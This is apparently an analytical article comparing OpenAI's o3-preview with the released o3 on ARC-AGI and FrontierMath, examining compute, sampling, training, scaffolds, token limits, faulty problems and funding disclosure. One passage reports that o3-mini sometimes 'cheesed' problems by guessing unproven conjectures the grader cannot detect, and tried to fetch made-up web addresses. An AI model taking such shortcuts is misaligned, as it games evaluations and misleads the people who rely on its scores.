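The o3-pro result seems to count against compute as the main cause, since the more expensive model scored no higher. But o3-pro may not have used nearly as much compute as o3-preview. At the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize later used to estimate o3-preview's costs, o3-pro's $4.16 per task would buy about 52,000 tokens, while o3-preview's 6-sample run used 335,000 per task. If o3-pro makes unbilled parallel attempts, its real total was higher, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. The result shows that paying more for the released model did not help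 on these puzzles, but it does not rule out that six samples would have helped.

Outside testers with API access could still run a better experiment before OpenAI shuts down the API version in December 2026. They could run the released o3 six times on each public evaluation task, take a vote among the answers, and compare the result with o3-preview's 82.8%. This would not reproduce OpenAI's unknown method of combining attempts, but it would give some idea of how much of the gap repeated sampling can close.

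Training on ARC puzzles could also have given o3-preview an advantage. OpenAI says it did not train the released o3 directly on them, not even on the public training set, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize considers some indirect exposure likely, since the tasks and discussions of them are widespread online. The two models therefore probably differ less in their exposure to the puzzles than "trained" and "untrained" suggest.

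If OpenAI's account is accurate, the released o3 is probably not a refined version of o3-preview, because a developer cannot easily remove particular examples from a model that has already learned from them. OpenAI more likely trained the released model separately or went back to a version that had not yet been trained on the puzzles.

The later scores help show how much of the jump from o1 to o3 depended on the puzzle training, which the December results left unclear. Without such training, o1 scored 32% at its high setting and the released o3 scored 60.8%. Most of the improvement over o1 therefore did not depend on the 300 training tasks, unless indirect exposure accounted for much of it.

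Product tuning is the hardest of the five to assess. ARC Prize says that OpenAI fine-tuned the released o3 for chat and product use, and that this gave it different strengths and weaknesses. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said on a livestream that the production model was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed than the December one. A model trained to answer quickly might stop reasoning too early on a hard puzzle. It might also be less careful about output format, which matters when a program grades the answers. Beger and colleagues followed ARC Prize in accepting only grids in the requested format, and found that a looser rule would have raised some models' scores on text. They do not connect this to product tuning. OpenAI has published no scores from before and after the tuning.

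All five differences came at once, so the scores don't show how much each one mattered. ARC Prize never tested o3-preview without the puzzle training or with a single sample, and OpenAI offers no version of the released o3 without the product tuning. Beger and colleagues write in a footnote that the reasons for the discrepancy are not known. That is fair, though it may be a little too cautious about compute. OpenAI said that the released o3 had less compute, and extra compute had raised the scores of both models, but we don't know how much of the gap it explains.

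### ARC-AGI-2 and Chollet's forecast

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, about three weeks before the release of o3. The tasks look the same as those in ARC-AGI-1, but most need several rules at once or a sequence of steps that depend on each other. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. The designers tried to leave out tasks that a program could solve by testing huge numbers of simple transformations. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* estimates that nearly half of the private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 could be solved this way.

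In ARC Prize's December 2024 report, Chollet wrote that, based on early data, ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30% even at high compute. He expected that a smart person would still score over 95% without training.

Every published score for the released models was far below 30%. o3 scored 1.9% at low effort, 2.9% at medium and 6.5% at high, and o3-pro scored 4.9%. Chollet was right that the test would be hard for these models, and may even have overestimated them. But his forecast was about o3-preview, and these scores don't show how o3-preview would have done with 1,024 samples.

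The only ARC-AGI-2 score for o3-preview is an estimate at low compute. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gave an estimated score of 4% for "o3-low". The released o3 did not exist yet, so this must refer to the 6-sample version of o3-preview. According to a note on ARC Prize's leaderboard that appears to belong to the same entry, the estimate is based on partial test results. It may have the same selection problem as the high-effort run, but ARC Prize doesn't say which tasks it used.

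The second half of the forecast is difficult to judge because Chollet did not define a smart person. ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public on candidate tasks, paying them $5 for each one they solved. At least two people solved each task in the final test sets, but on average, participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. The average participant therefore scored well above o3 but well below 95%.

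On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview's 6-sample run scored 15 to 23 points higher than the released o3 at high and medium effort. On ARC-AGI-2, its estimated 4% falls between the released model's 2.9% and 6.5%. The absence of a clear lead on the newer puzzles may mean that o3-preview's advantage on ARC-AGI-1 came from training on that test's puzzles, but it doesn't establish this.

The scores are too low to support this argument. On a set of 120 tasks, 4% is about five tasks and 2.9% is three or four. ARC Prize does not generally treat scores below 5% as meaningful, and its results for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, show why. At the launch, eWeek listed o3-mini at high effort with 0%. By May, *ARC-AGI-2* listed it at the same setting with 3.0%, level with o3 at medium effort, although the two were more than 18 points apart on ARC-AGI-1. Models that differ greatly can score about the same on a test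 that nearly every model fails, so the similar scores of o3-preview and the released o3 are very little help in explaining why they differed on ARC-AGI-1.

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 is now 95%, according to Epoch AI.

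## OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath and Epoch AI's 10%

ARC Prize tested both o3 models itself. For FrontierMath, however, OpenAI produced the 25.2% score in December 2024 and Epoch AI produced the score of about 10% in April 2025, each with its own software. OpenAI could run the test alone because it had commissioned the problems and had access to them. Epoch AI writes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on its test methods, that it was not involved in OpenAI's runs.

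| | December 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Model | o3-preview | released o3 |
| Problems | 180, according to Epoch AI | 290 |
| Python | not disclosed | yes |
| Samples per problem | not disclosed | 1 |
| Score | 25.2%, with a lower score of about 7% on the same bar | about 10% |

### What OpenAI claimed in December

On the livestream, Chen's only explanation of how o3 had reached 25% was the phrase "aggressive test time settings". That wording appears in Coconote's transcript and in the transcript of *o3 - wow*, a video commentary that replays the clip. TechCrunch's April 2025 article, which BusinessGhana reposted, quotes him as saying "aggressive test-time compute settings". He had used the phrase "test time compute" a few moments earlier, about the programming contest site Codeforces. Adding "compute" makes his statement sound slightly more specific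 than it was, since "settings" could also cover tools or a scaffold.

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a thread reproduced in the blog post *o3 oh my* that o3 had improved the best result on "FrontierMath 2024-11-26" "from 2% to 25%". The 2% came from Epoch AI's tests of earlier models, which used different software from OpenAI's, so this comparison mixed two testers' methods.

OpenAI did not say how many samples o3 generated for each problem, whether it could run Python, how it chose a final answer, or what the run cost. ARC Prize had at least published sample and token counts for the puzzle scores.

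One commenter in the forum thread *o3* estimated the cost of the FrontierMath run from a figure for the ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's chart put the 1,024-sample run at roughly $3,644 a task. At that rate, the FrontierMath run would have cost about $1 million for 290 problems, or $656,000 for 180. Either way, each correct answer would have cost about $14,500, probably more than the fee of a specialist in the right field. But this assumes that OpenAI spent as much on each mathematics problem as on each puzzle in its most expensive run. There is no evidence for that, so the real cost could have been far lower or higher.

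### The two shades of the bar

The bar for o3 had a darker lower part and a lighter upper part. The whole bar reached 25.2%, and viewers had to estimate the height of the darker part, which the *o3* thread puts at about 7%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later wrote only that the announcement contained two very different scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%.

Chen did not explain the shading, but two clues suggest that the darker part showed the score from single attempts. Hongyu Ren, the OpenAI researcher who presented the smaller o3-mini on the same livestream, said that the solid bars on one of his charts were pass@1, meaning single attempts. The o1 charts that Interconnects discussed also used solid bars for single attempts, with shading for majority votes. The narrator of *o3 - wow* read the FrontierMath bar the same way, but acknowledged that OpenAI had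 not said so.

The lighter part is harder to interpret. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI described the 25.2% as pass@1, in a comment that *o3 oh my* quotes. He contrasted it with o1-preview, which had solved about 2% of the problems in one attempt and about 6% when Epoch AI gave it eight attempts and counted any success. The *o3* thread first guessed that the lighter part showed a vote over about 128 samples, and later added that it was not a pass@n score.

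These descriptions can be reconciled if the system writes 64 solutions but submits only one answer, chosen by vote. Calling its score pass@1 would be loose, but the system would have had only one chance to be marked correct. Besiroglu may have meant this, or he may have meant one very long attempt.

A vote could produce a jump of this size. Suppose o3-preview averaged 7% in single attempts and scored 25.2% after a vote. Even if all its correct answers were on the problems that the vote got right, it would have solved those problems in only about 28% of attempts (7 ÷ 25.2). The correct answer would therefore have to win with well under half the votes, which is possible on FrontierMath because wrong answers to a problem will rarely match.

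Longer reasoning could also have produced OpenAI's higher score for o3. Glazer had read the reasoning from a high-scoring run of o3-mini and described it as extremely long, with the model catching its own errors and backtracking. He did not claim to know how OpenAI had got the higher scores for either model. About three months after the announcement, he wrote that they might reflect "some combination of extreme compute, tool use, scaffolding, majority vote, etc."

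The darker part was therefore very probably o3-preview's score in ordinary single attempts. The lighter part showed its score with more resources, most likely with one final answer per problem. OpenAI has not explained what those resources were.

### Epoch AI's test of the released o3

Epoch AI published its result on 18 April 2025, two days after o3's release. It used 290 of the 300 problems in the main FrontierMath set, excluding ten it had made public. The name of the 290-problem set ends in "private", which means only that the problems are unpublished, not that OpenAI had never seen them.

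In Epoch AI's scaffold, the model receives one problem and can reason about it, run Python code and submit an answer when it is confident. Each run may take up to 30 seconds and keeps no variables from earlier runs. The function the model submits as its answer also has 30 seconds to finish. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. The instructions recommend making a plan first and checking the answer before submitting it. The scaffold also has a token limit, which was lower in April 2025 than it is now.

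The released o3 scored about 10%, or roughly 29 problems. Crouse reports that o4-mini scored highest in the test, at 15% to 19%, but she does not explain the range. It is consistent with a score of 17% plus or minus one standard error, but it could also cover different levels of reasoning effort. o3-mini came second and o3 third, ahead of o1 and models from xAI and Anthropic.

o3 finished behind two smaller models, which is odd because it had beaten o4-mini by 11 points on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort. o3-mini's lead could easily be chance, because Glazer gives its score as 11%, about one point above o3's. o4-mini's lead is less likely to be chance, because its score of 17% would be about two and a half standard errors above o3's. OpenAI had presented o3 in December as far ahead of every other model on these problems, but o4-mini, which it released with o3 in April, was probably better at them.

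### Could chance explain the gap?

If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For the two FrontierMath scores this gives:

√(0.252 × 0.748 ÷ 180) = 3.2 points

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 290) = 1.8 points

The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²) = 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is about four times that, and chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in ten thousand tries. Epoch AI's score is only known to be "around 10%", but even at 11% the gap would be almost four standard errors.

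The commenter who estimated the cost in the *o3* thread also calculated a rough 95% interval of 20% to 30% for the December score, but warned that the usual formula assumes all the problems come from one pool, while FrontierMath deliberately mixes difficulties. This makes the interval too wide as an estimate of how much the score would vary if the same test were repeated, because problems that the model always or never solves add no variation between runs. Overlap between the 180 problems and the 290 would also tend to make the comparison more reliable, because both models would face many of the same problems. Chance is therefore even less likely to explain the difference in scores than the calculation suggests.

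The 25.2% is strange, however, because no whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives that score. 45 correct answers would be 25.0%, and 46 would be 25.6%. Removing a few faulty problems wouldn't explain it, because a single run on any set of 164 to 201 problems can't produce 25.2%.

OpenAI may have averaged several runs. Three would be enough to produce the reported score, since 136 correct answers out of 540 is 25.2%. Averaging would fit Besiroglu's description of the score as pass@1, which testers often estimate from repeated attempts. It would also make the December score less dependent on luck.

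OpenAI may instead have used a different set of problems. The same commenter had estimated from Epoch AI's breakdown by subject that FrontierMath contained about 290 problems, and 73 out of 290 is 25.2%. But that match could be a coincidence, since nearly three in ten set sizes around 290 allow a score that rounds to 25.2%. McAleese also named the November version, which has 180 problems according to Epoch AI. An average over runs seems more likely, though only OpenAI can confirm it.

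### Possible reasons for the gap

Epoch AI offers three possible reasons why its results differ from OpenAI's: a more powerful scaffold at OpenAI, more test-time compute, and the different set of problems. It had given almost the same list for o3-mini before OpenAI released o3, which may be why the list omits a fourth possibility, that OpenAI had tested a different model.

The choice of problems can explain only part of the gap. Suppose the later set still contained all 180 of the November problems, and the roughly 29 problems the released o3 solved were all among them. Its score on the 180 would be 16%. If the 180 also included all ten public problems, and o3 could solve every one, its score would be 22%. This is still below 25.2%, and it assumes o3 failed every problem Epoch AI added after November. A more realistic difference in difficulty might account for a few points.

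The scaffold could matter more. OpenAI has not described the one it used, but a better one might save earlier results, let calculations run longer, or make the model check its work. The gap was also large for o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's.

More compute is the best-supported of the three explanations, because OpenAI itself mentioned it when Chen attributed the December score to aggressive settings. On the usual reading of the chart's shading, o3-preview went from about 7% to 25.2% without any change to the model. That increase is larger than the gap between OpenAI's 25.2% in December and Epoch AI's 10% in April, so the settings alone are enough to explain the whole gap. Compute may not account for all of the increase, since OpenAI could also have switched on tools or changed the scaffold for the higher score.

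The chart also gives little sign that the released o3 was worse at mathematics than o3-preview under ordinary conditions. The released model scored higher, 10% to 7%, though the difference is only a little more than one standard error. The comparison is not quite fair, because Epoch AI let o3 use Python and OpenAI may not have done so for the darker part of the bar. If OpenAI did not, the released model might have been weaker, since it had Python to help it match o3-preview's score.

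OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said on the April livestream that the released o3 might show "disparities" in benchmark results because it was tuned for practical use and speed, BusinessGhana reports. He said OpenAI had made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general, and he still thought it was "a much better model". He added that users would not have to wait as long for an answer.

Zhou's account is plausible, and it agrees with what OpenAI told ARC Prize about the released model. But in the published quotations he discusses benchmarks in general and doesn't mention FrontierMath. A model that stops reasoning sooner will answer faster and may solve fewer hard problems, so his explanation overlaps with Epoch AI's point about compute. He did not say what the released o3 would score in the December settings or what o3-preview would score in Epoch AI's test, either of which would have shown how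 much of the gap came from the model.

### Whether the announcement was misleading

TechCrunch wrote that the discrepancy did not mean OpenAI had lied, "per se", because the December results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. Chen had also mentioned the aggressive settings in the same sentence as the 25%. OpenAI called the livestream "Early evals for OpenAI o3" (Willison 2024, *Live blog*), and Altman said near the start that the company was not launching the model that day, so anyone listening closely had reason to expect that the product might differ. Crouse concluded that readers don't have to distrust benchmarks but should check which version of the model and of the test a score refers to.

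This defence is sound on honesty, because nobody has produced evidence that o3-preview did not score 25.2%. It is much weaker on whether people came away with the right impression.

The lower score was on the chart, but nobody on the livestream mentioned it, and McAleese's written summary left it out. Chen compared o3's best result with the "offerings out there", which were products people could use. OpenAI had not given those products the same resources. Altman ended the livestream by saying the full o3 would follow shortly after o3-mini, which he expected around the end of January. People could reasonably take the 25% as a preview of what customers would soon have.

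Customers never got the performance OpenAI had demonstrated. When only o3-mini was available, Glazer was already "pretty sure there is no publicly accessible way" to reach the higher scores, and Epoch AI's test of o3 the following month gave no reason to think otherwise. TechCrunch called the shortfall "a bit of a moot point" because o4-mini and o3-mini did better than o3 on FrontierMath and OpenAI was about to release the more powerful o3-pro. Customers did have a better option than o3, but o4-mini's 15% to 19% was still well below 25%.

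The 25% figure was also the one that others repeated. A month after the announcement, Fortune (2025) reported o3's score as "a shade over 25%", compared with less than 2% for GPT-4 and Gemini, in an article that urged readers to scrutinise OpenAI's claims. Besiroglu, who had expected a model to reach 25% around the end of 2025, said o3 had reached it about a year early.

In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, describes being "really freaked out" by the announcement. When the author asked Glazer about it the next day, he was also shocked and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. By March 2025, the author had concluded that both of them had read too much into the score. o3-mini, which OpenAI said could reach 32% on FrontierMath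 with Python, seemed unable to solve any recent olympiad problem.

OpenAI's presentation was only partly to blame for that. The author thought the main reason was that olympiad problems require proofs, while FrontierMath checks only the final answer. The range of difficulty added to the confusion. In the days after the announcement, Glazer said that about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems were at the level of an olympiad or a strong undergraduate, half required graduate knowledge, and a quarter were research problems. The best-known remark about the test was the mathematician Terence Tao's prediction that AI would be unable to solve its problems for several years, but he was talking about the hardest ones. Glazer said o3 had solved some problems at every level but probably still struggled with the hardest. People could therefore easily have overrated a score of 25% even if every customer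 had been able to obtain it.

The announcement was misleading about the product, although the score itself was probably genuine. OpenAI knew that o3-preview had two very different scores and chose to talk about the one that depended on unusual settings. It could easily have printed the lower score on the bar and said what each shade meant. Even a score of about 7% would have been more than three times the best earlier result.

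## How test settings and faulty problems moved FrontierMath scores

OpenAI and Epoch AI also got very different results for o3-mini, the smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. Both ran it at high reasoning effort, but OpenAI reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath and Epoch AI measured 11%. Customers could use o3-mini, so this gap is less likely than the o3 gap to come from OpenAI testing an unreleased model.

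The 32% was one of several scores that OpenAI published for the model.

| Tester | Attempts per problem | Python | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | no | about 9% |
| OpenAI | 8, any success counts | no | 20% |
| OpenAI | 1 | yes | 32% |
| Epoch AI | 1 | yes | 11% |

The 20% score for o3-mini is pass@8, meaning that a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is right. A user could not get that performance in practice without knowing which of the eight answers was right. The 32% score counts only first attempts, but o3-mini could run Python.

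o3-mini solved 9% of the problems on a single attempt and 20% at least once in eight attempts. If every problem had been equally hard for it, the eight-attempt figure would have been 53% (1 − 0.91⁸), so its successes were concentrated on a small group of problems.

A majority vote over o3-mini's eight attempts could not have scored above 20%, because it can only choose an answer that one of them produced. Going from one attempt to eight added about 11 points, or 3.7 for each doubling. At that rate, o3-mini would have needed about 80 attempts and a perfect checker to reach 32%. OpenAI must have changed something besides the number of attempts.

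Access to Python was one change, but probably not the main one. Epoch AI's scaffold also lets the model run Python, and o3-mini scored only about two points higher on that scaffold than in OpenAI's test without tools. OpenAI's Python tool may have been better, since Epoch AI's stops each program after 30 seconds and makes the model start afresh every time.

OpenAI and Epoch AI also used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's. o3-mini solved about 32 of the 290. Even if all 32 were in OpenAI's set, and o3-mini could also solve the ten public problems that Epoch AI left out, it would have scored 23% on OpenAI's set. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because the gap is more than five standard errors.

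The results by difficulty suggest that OpenAI's setup helped most on hard problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's claim that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the hardest tier, T3, close to the model's overall score. But Epoch AI found that the model did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. Longer reasoning could explain the difference, since easy problems need less of it. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's breakdown was for medium reasoning effort.

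One mathematician who had written a FrontierMath problem complained in the comments on that post about how hard it was to find out a model's score. He later added that OpenAI was probably reporting its "best internal version" of o3-mini. If he meant a different model from the one released, o3-mini would have the same problem as o3. But he was relying on a comment by Glazer, who wrote only about getting more performance out of the model, which fits a difference in settings better.

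### Inside the high-scoring run

OpenAI sent Epoch AI the raw reasoning from part of an o3-mini run in OpenAI's own scaffold. In these very long traces, Glazer saw the model catch its own errors by carrying on a dialogue with itself until it found a solution it was confident in. He thought the public could not get the same performance.

For *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked fourteen mathematicians to examine 29 of the traces, 13 of which had ended in a correct answer. This 45% should not be read as another score for o3-mini, because Epoch AI did not have all the traces and the post does not explain how the 29 were chosen. Epoch AI also lacked OpenAI's code and tools, so it could not repeat the run.

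About 75% of the traces contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. If that means 22 of the 29, at least six of the thirteen correct solutions contained a hallucination. This supports Glazer's account that the model could recover from its errors, although some of the hallucinations may not have affected the answer.

Some of the reasoning's length was wasted. One o3-mini trace looped through statements that it had the final answer, with occasional expressions of doubt and repeated arithmetic. More checking would not have fixed many of the wrong solutions, because the mathematicians judged only three of the sixteen to be very close to correct.

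The model also took shortcuts that FrontierMath cannot detect. In one case it guessed a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct solutions. Skipping the proof, which might take a person most of the time, lets a model try more ideas within the same number of tokens.

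It isn't clear from the traces whether the scaffold gave o3-mini a working internet connection or the model only acted as if it had one. One reviewer saw the model trying to fetch web pages from addresses it had made up.

### The token limit

Very long reasoning might not have fitted within the token limit of Epoch AI's test. On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit from 100,000 to 1,000,000 tokens per problem because models were exceeding it increasingly often. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) also gives a limit of 100,000 for October 2025. Epoch AI lists no earlier increase, so the released o3 and o3-mini very probably had the same limit.

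Everything the model reads and writes, including the output of its Python programs, counts towards the token limit. Once the total reaches 660,000 tokens, the model has to submit an answer in its next message. If the total passes 1,000,000 before the model submits one, the conversation ends and the problem counts as unsolved.

If Epoch AI used the same proportions under the old limit, a model had to submit its answer after 66,000 tokens. o3-preview wrote almost that many, about 56,000, in an average attempt at an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that most adults could solve.

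A tight token limit can lower a score because the model may run out of tokens before it answers, or have to submit a guess in the middle of a calculation that would have succeeded. Epoch AI also tells the model about the limit, so it may choose a quicker method or skip a check to save tokens. The effect is largest on hard problems, because they take the longest. FrontierMath counts missing answers as wrong, which makes the score too low. Missing answers had the opposite effect on ARC Prize's partial high-effort score for o3, making it too high.

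The best measurement of the token limit's effect comes from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It scored 25% under the old limit and ran out of tokens on 3% of the problems. When Epoch AI gave it ten times as many tokens, it scored 29% and never ran out. Even if GPT-5 solved all of those 3% the second time, they would account for only three of the four extra points.

The remaining point could easily be luck. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p*. Its chance of solving it at least once in two attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)², which exceeds *p* by *p*(1 − *p*). That difference is also the variance of a single attempt. For GPT-5, the average difference was 5.4 points, so the standard deviation of one run's score on 290 problems was

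√(0.054 ÷ 290) = 1.4 points.

Two runs of the same model would therefore typically differ by a point or two with no change of settings at all.

The old token limit is unlikely to explain the whole difference between OpenAI's 25% for o3-preview and Epoch AI's 10% for the released o3. For the limit to account for all 15 points, o3 would have had to run out of tokens on at least 44 of the 290 problems and otherwise have solved all 44. GPT-5 ran out on about nine. o3 may have needed more tokens than GPT-5 for the same problem, but Epoch AI's reason for raising the limit suggests that earlier models reached it less often.

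Even 1 million tokens can be too few for newer models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with up to 10 million tokens per attempt. When the text grew too long for a model, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary of it. Scores on FrontierMath kept rising well beyond the usual limit.

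That study, from the UK's AI Security Institute, used only 12 FrontierMath problems and did not test o3 on them. It also allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. In one version of the test, the model was shown whether each answer was correct, a large advantage over a normal FrontierMath run. The result shows that a fixed limit can hide some of a model's ability, but not how much of o3's ability it hid.

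### More attempts and other tools

Epoch AI's October 2025 experiment with GPT-5 also better shows how much repeated sampling can help on these problems. Epoch AI ran the model 32 times on the 290 problems, with the larger token limit, and counted how many it solved at least once.

| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
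| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of runs helped less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never score above 50%, however many runs it was given. The rise from 29% to 46% is still large, but it depends on a perfect checker to pick out the correct answers. A majority vote would gain less, because on some of the additional problems solved, the correct answer appeared in only one or two of the 32 runs.

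Epoch AI had also run o4-mini 20 times, and it solved 33% of the problems at least once, about twice the 17% or so it scored in Epoch AI's April test. Some released OpenAI models could therefore find correct answers to more than 25% of FrontierMath if run enough times. The experiment does not show whether a vote could have identified enough of those answers, and Epoch AI did not do the same experiment with o3.

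Web search also made a difference. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, 16 times on the same problems, and Epoch AI graded the answers. The agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any run. Epoch AI attributes this to search, because some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure results that a model can look up and adapt.

Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, but a bug in its software set the effort to medium. With the intended setting and the old token limit, GPT-5 scored 27% instead of 25%.

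### Errors in the problems

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in 2024, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these flags were valid.

After people checked the problems, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June. In Tiers 1–3, the main set on which it had tested o3, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed five. In Tier 4, a later set of 50 especially hard problems, it corrected 12 and removed seven. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%.

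A problem can be faulty even when the mathematics behind it is sound. Its author may have left a condition out of the question or made a mistake in the reference answer, or the script that compares answers may reject a correct one. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in the wording of one of the ten public problems. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, giving 281718171540, but the reference answer was for the question the author had meant to ask.

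*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes another public problem, which contained a definition that made no sense as written. Its writer, a mathematician, noticed the error within five minutes, although the problem had been online for four months. The problem's author accepted the correction but pointed out that models had produced approximately correct answers, so they seemed to have understood what he meant. An error therefore does not always make a problem impossible to solve. Outsiders could find such errors only in the public problems, because the others were secret.

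Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical" and reported that all scores were higher on the corrected version, with similar rankings. A faulty problem could also have raised a score, for example if a model made the same mistake as the problem's author, but this evidently happened less often than models losing credit for correct answers.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If a share *f* of the reference answers is wrong and nobody can earn credit on those problems, then

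observed score = (1 − *f*) × score on a corrected test.

If *f* is one third, an observed score of 10% corresponds to 10 ÷ (2/3) = 15%, and an observed score of 25% corresponds to 37.5%. If all 42% of the problems had earned no credit, the corresponding scores would be about 17% and 43%.

This assumes that the model would solve corrected versions of the faulty problems at the same rate as the others, and that errors were equally common in the 180 problems OpenAI used and the 290 Epoch AI used. Either assumption could be wrong. Faults might be more common in complicated problems, which the model would often fail anyway, so the correction would add less to the score.

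On these assumptions, correcting for the faulty problems raises both scores by half and widens the gap between them from 15 percentage points to 22.5, so the errors do not help explain why OpenAI and Epoch AI got different results. The errors matter more for interpreting a FrontierMath score. A perfect mathematician would have scored about 67% on a test with a third of its answers wrong, so 25% was closer to the highest achievable score than it appeared.

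The errors also change how to interpret Epoch AI's October 2025 experiment. In all the runs Epoch AI had collected from every model, 165 of the 290 problems had been solved at least once, which left 125 unsolved. If a third of the 290 problems could not earn credit, about 97 of the 125 unsolved problems were impossible to get right. Epoch AI had also picked ten unsolved problems at random and run GPT-5 another 100 times on each, to check whether it could solve more with enough attempts. It solved none of them, but on the same assumption, about eight of the ten would have been faulty.

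### The released o3 on the corrected problems

Epoch AI's page *o3* gives the released model a score of 33% in mathematics. Its pages *o4-mini* and *o3-mini* give those models 36% and 19%.

These are very probably scores on the corrected Tiers 1–3, judging by the numbers. The same three models score between 77% and 98% on the school-level mathematics tests listed on those pages, and Tier 4 would be far too hard for them. Epoch AI added new scores for some notable models after the correction, according to a post reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. That would explain why models from early 2025 score so much higher than Epoch AI first measured.

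The token limit is less certain. The instructions for the corrected version set it at 1,000,000, so any new run of o3 would have had ten times the tokens it had in April 2025. But Epoch AI may have reused some old answers. It regraded existing answers after finding a grading fault in one Tier 4 problem in January 2026, and reran the models only when the question itself was faulty.

If 33% is o3's score on the corrected test, the 10% that Epoch AI measured in April 2025 seriously underestimated what the released model could do. The model did not change between the two scores, so the difference came from the problems, the test settings and perhaps a little chance.

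The correction alone probably did not produce the whole increase. The table shows how many of the 123 corrected problems each model would have to solve to reach its new score. It assumes that these problems earned no credit before, that all of them are among the 285 unpublished problems that remain, and that each model still solves the same number of the other 162. For o4-mini's old score, it uses 17%, the middle of the 15% to 19% range.

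| Model | First score | Newer score | Solved of the 162 unchanged problems | Needed of the 123 corrected problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 11% | 19% | 32 (20%) | 22 (18%) |
| o4-mini | about 17% | 36% | 49 (30%) | 54 (44%) |
| o3 | about 10% | 33% | 29 (18%) | 65 (53%) |

Correcting the faulty problems is enough to explain the difference in o3-mini's scores if the model solves the corrected problems at about the same rate as the others. To explain the difference in o3's scores, o3 would have to solve the corrected problems three times as often as the others, which is hard to believe unless the faulty problems were unusually easy. If they were, o3-mini should have benefited too.

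The most obvious explanation for the rest of o3's gain is the larger token limit. It would have helped o3 more than o3-mini if o3 reasoned for longer and ran out of tokens more often. But GPT-5 gained only four points from the same change, so the old limit would have to have held o3 back much more. Epoch AI may also have used a higher reasoning effort than in April 2025, or other changes to its software may have raised the score. Epoch AI could separate these effects by running o3 on the corrected problems with the old limit.

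The newer scores also put o3 14 points ahead of o3-mini, whereas in the April results it had, oddly, scored slightly lower. o3 is now only three points behind o4-mini, a small enough gap that the two may be equally good at these problems.

The released o3's 33% on the corrected test can't be compared directly with the 25% OpenAI announced in December 2024, because o3-preview earned the 25% on 180 uncorrected problems, with settings that OpenAI has not disclosed. o3-preview would probably have scored higher on the corrected test too, perhaps 37.5% to 43% on the simple assumptions above. That would put it ahead of the released model, but by less than in the original comparison of 25% with 10%. The estimate is too rough to show that the released o3 was worse at mathematics.

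If OpenAI kept o3-preview's answers from December 2024, it could regrade them against the corrected reference answers without running the model again. This would work only for problems whose questions Epoch AI left unchanged.

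## Who paid for FrontierMath and who could see the problems

OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath problems and owned them. Few people outside OpenAI and Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, knew this when OpenAI announced the 25% score. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know either. After the arrangement became widely known in January 2025, people asked whether o3-preview, or the team that built it, had benefited from seeing the problems in advance.

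### How the arrangement came to light

Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI required Epoch AI to get permission before publicly naming OpenAI. Epoch AI asked for permission before it launched FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper therefore do not mention OpenAI. Epoch AI posted the fifth version on 20 December, a few hours before the o3 livestream. That version added a footnote, which The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark."

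"Support" could have meant money, technical advice or both. Readers could not have told from the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, points out that Epoch AI had promoted FrontierMath as a set of "new and unpublished" problems, which was supposed to ensure that they had not been in a model's training data.

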